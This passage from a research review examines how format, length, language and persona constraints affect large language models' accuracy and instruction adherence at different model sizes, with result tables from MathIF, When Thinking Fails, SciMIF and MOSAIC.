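| Qwen3 14B | 71.4% | 64.3% | 7.1 | 1.25 | 50.7% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 65.2% | 48.6% | 16.7 | 1.48 | 26.4% |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 67.1% | 51.0% | 16.2 | 1.49 | 39.3% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 59.8% | 36.4% | 23.3 | 1.58 | 22.1% |
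| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 52.9% | 51.9% | 1.0 | 1.02 | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 46.9% | 37.1% | 9.8 | 1.18 | 9.1% |
| **32 billion parameters or more** | | | | | |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.6% | 70.0% | 2.6 | 1.10 | 43.8% |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 71.4% | 57.6% | 13.8 | 1.48 | 42.6% |
| R1 Llama 70B | 71.2% | 54.1% | 17.1 | 1.59 | 41.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.0% | 68.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 40.2% |
| OlympicCoder 32B | 59.3% | 54.5% | 4.8 | 1.12 | 36.0% |
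| s1 32B | 62.9% | 61.0% | 1.9 | 1.05 | 21.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 65.5% | 67.6% | −2.1 | 0.94 | 15.5% |

The average loss is 10.9 points in the smallest group, 11.0 in the middle one and 5.8 in the largest. These averages mix models with very different training, so comparisons within a series are more informative.

In the R1 Qwen series, the accuracy loss falls steadily from 21.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 13.8 at 32 billion. The larger models also followed the constraints more often, so their smaller losses don't come from ignoring them. Size clearly helps when the loss is measured in points, but the constraints multiplied errors by 1.45 to 1.49 at every size. In the two R1 Llama models, the loss in points is also smaller at 70 billion parameters, while the error ratio is about 1.6 in both. In these series, the larger models seem to lose fewer points only because they are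 better at math to begin with.

Even measured in percentage points, the accuracy loss shrinks slowly with scale. A power law with no floor, fitted to the smallest and largest R1 Qwen models, gives an exponent g of about 0.14, compared with the roughly 0.4 that the work on superposition suggests. With an exponent of 0.14, halving the loss would take about 140 times as many parameters.

The Qwen3 results are better evidence that scale protects accuracy. The 4- and 32-billion-parameter models met all the constraints equally often, about 44% of the time, but the smaller model lost 9.5 points of accuracy and the larger one lost 2.6. The error ratio was also lower for the larger model, at 1.10 compared with 1.30. With 420 problems, each loss has a standard error of perhaps 2 or 3 points, so the difference is probably real but far from certain.

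The rest of the Qwen3 series is less regular. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 7.1 points of accuracy, compared with 3.1 for the 8-billion one, but it also met all the constraints in 51% of replies, compared with 38% for the 8-billion one. The smaller model may have lost less accuracy partly because it followed fewer of the instructions.

Two other series, Qwen2.5-Math and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have only two sizes each. The accuracy loss grew with size in Qwen2.5-Math, from almost nothing to 9.8 points, while Open-Reasoner-Zero went from a 1-point loss to a 2-point gain. Both series met all the constraints in fewer than a sixth of replies, so their results are weak evidence about how compliance affects accuracy.

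Training again mattered more than size. QwQ 32B and R1 Qwen 32B have the same number of parameters, similar accuracy without constraints and similar adherence to them, but QwQ lost 2.1 points of accuracy when constraints were added and R1 Qwen lost 13.8. The difference between those losses is larger than the difference between the losses of the smallest and largest R1 Qwen models.

MathIF comes close to measuring a joint penalty across model sizes, but it can't provide an interaction term because the table pools problems with one, two and three constraints, and each problem appears with only one set. None of the constraints involves a persona or a safe tone. Some, such as a 500-word limit, could lower accuracy by cutting the working short, and a reply in another language might be harder to score.

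### Reasoning can weaken adherence

In the same study, Fu and colleagues found that training a model to reason often makes it worse at following instructions, whether the training uses long worked examples or reinforcement learning. Models followed instructions less well as their reasoning got longer, perhaps because more text then separated the instruction from the answer. Limiting the reasoning improved adherence but lowered math accuracy.

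Prompting a model to reason step by step can have a similar effect without extra training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason before answering prompts from two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. Each IFEval prompt contains one to three checkable instructions, while the instructions in a ComplexBench prompt can depend on one another. Adherence to the instructions fell in nearly all the models on IFEval and in all of them on ComplexBench. The table shows results for the four Llama models.

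| Constraints met, direct → with reasoning | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% → 40.7% | 36.0% → 26.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4% → 61.9% | 50.0% → 45.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% → 59.0% | 55.8% → 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% → 77.3% | 66.8% → 60.2% |

On IFEval, the 1- and 70-billion-parameter models both lost 8.3 points. The larger model failed far less often to begin with, so its failure rate rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the smaller one. The losses on ComplexBench don't shrink steadily as models get larger either.

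Li and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning helped with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual wording rules. It did harm when the model focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added a helpful explanation that broke one. They also measured the models' internal attention scores, which show how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. While the models wrote their answers, the scores for the words of the constraints were lower if the models had reasoned first.

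Model size did affect how well self-revision worked. When the Llama models checked and revised answers they had produced with reasoning on IFEval, adherence fell by about 6 points at 1 billion parameters but rose by 3 points at 3 billion, 6 at 8 billion and 7 at 70 billion. On ComplexBench, only the largest of the four improved, by less than 2 points. Small models may be unable to spot their own violations, which fits the finding that extra warnings about irrelevant personas helped only the largest models.

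These results seem to conflict with the 15-point gain that reasoning gave Qwen3.5 27B in *ComplexIF*. However, Li and colleagues mostly prompted 2024 models to reason, while Qwen3.5 has a built-in reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has one, and it lost less than a point on each test when that mode was on. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to weaken adherence, and whether it does probably depends on how the developer trains it.

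### Science answers that are both right and usable

Very large models can still lose accuracy when constraints are added, as GPT-5.2 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did in *SciMIF*. *SciMIF* adds requirements to science questions, including JSON output, a set number of decimal places, a prescribed method and all-lowercase text. The researchers checked that none of these requirements changed the correct answer.

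The paper's text gives no figures for these losses, and the comparison covers only two models, from different developers. The result shows that a model with many parameters can still have such losses, but not whether a smaller Qwen3.5 would have lost more.

*SciMIF* does report adherence at several sizes. The table shows the share of replies that met every requirement, averaged over five sciences.

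| Model | Parameters used at a time | All requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8 billion | 51.4% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 14 billion | 53.1% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 38 billion | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 3 billion | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 10 billion | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 17 billion | 57.4% |

Adherence rises with size among the three mixture-of-experts Qwen models, though most of the gain comes at the last step. InternVL3.5 shows no such gain. Adherence also dips from the 27- to the 122-billion-parameter Qwen, which the paper treats as a sign that scale alone doesn't help. However, those two models differ in architecture as well as size, since the 27-billion-parameter model is not a mixture of experts and uses all its parameters for each token.

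In *SciMIF*, fewer than 30% of any tested model's replies were correct and met all the requirements, and about 20% were correct but broke at least one. Correct answers were only slightly more likely than wrong ones to meet the requirements, with correlations ranging from 0.01 for Grok 4 Fast to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high adherence score is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are correct.

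In one failure, a requirement conflicted with normal scientific notation. The model correctly worked out the range of resistance that would keep a metal rod still and set out its steps as instructed, but the prompt demanded all-lowercase text and the model used the usual capital letters for quantities such as resistance and magnetic field. Renaming the symbols could have avoided this, but it would have made the reply harder for a physics student to read.

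### A fall from 93% to 27%

The largest reported drop in accuracy from a constraint is from 93% to 27% on GSM8K. It comes from a 2026 paper by Mittal, who combined IFEval requirements with other tasks of increasing difficulty. Kutomanov's review of the field cites it as an example of a format requirement ruining the solution.

The figure comes from a single model, so it isn't evidence about scale. The review identifies neither the model nor the requirement. A loss of 66 points on easy problems suggests that the model didn't write out its working or that the scorer missed correct answers, since both have caused large losses in other experiments with output formats.

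Mittal's other results, as Kutomanov reports them, are less extreme. Adding a second task lowered adherence to the form requirements by 2% to 21%. Adherence fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements that applied to the end of the reply, and hardly fell for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored adherence to 90% to 100%, and would add only a few tokens to the tutoring service's prompts.

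### Persona, safety and format on one task

None of these benchmarks tests every on/off combination of a persona, a safety requirement and a format while also checking whether the answer is correct, though several do part of this. ComplexIF includes personas and tones, but a language model judges them in a separate set of tasks that has no answer key. MathIF has an answer key and several model sizes, but no personas or safety rules.

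Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, put the most varied business requirements into one prompt. In their benchmark, MOSAIC, models write marketing emails, product reviews, help pages and internal memos under up to 20 constraints, including a set tone, JSON output, and cautious wording such as a ban on unsupported superlatives. These tasks are close to what a company would ask for, but a marketing email has no single correct answer, so the benchmark measures only compliance.

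In MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues also measure the share of replies that satisfy both constraints in each pair. This rate depends on how hard each constraint is as well as on whether the two interact. For example, a model that keeps the right tone in 60% of replies and writes valid JSON in 60% will do both in 36% if the two are independent. Only a rate clearly below 36% would suggest that the constraints interfere with each other.

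Jadhav and colleagues ran the closest experiment with scored answers, crossing formats, personas and levels of urgency on programming problems. It had no safety requirement, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of the five models tested. Vasileva lists the effect of many constraints on the accuracy of the main task as a question for future work.
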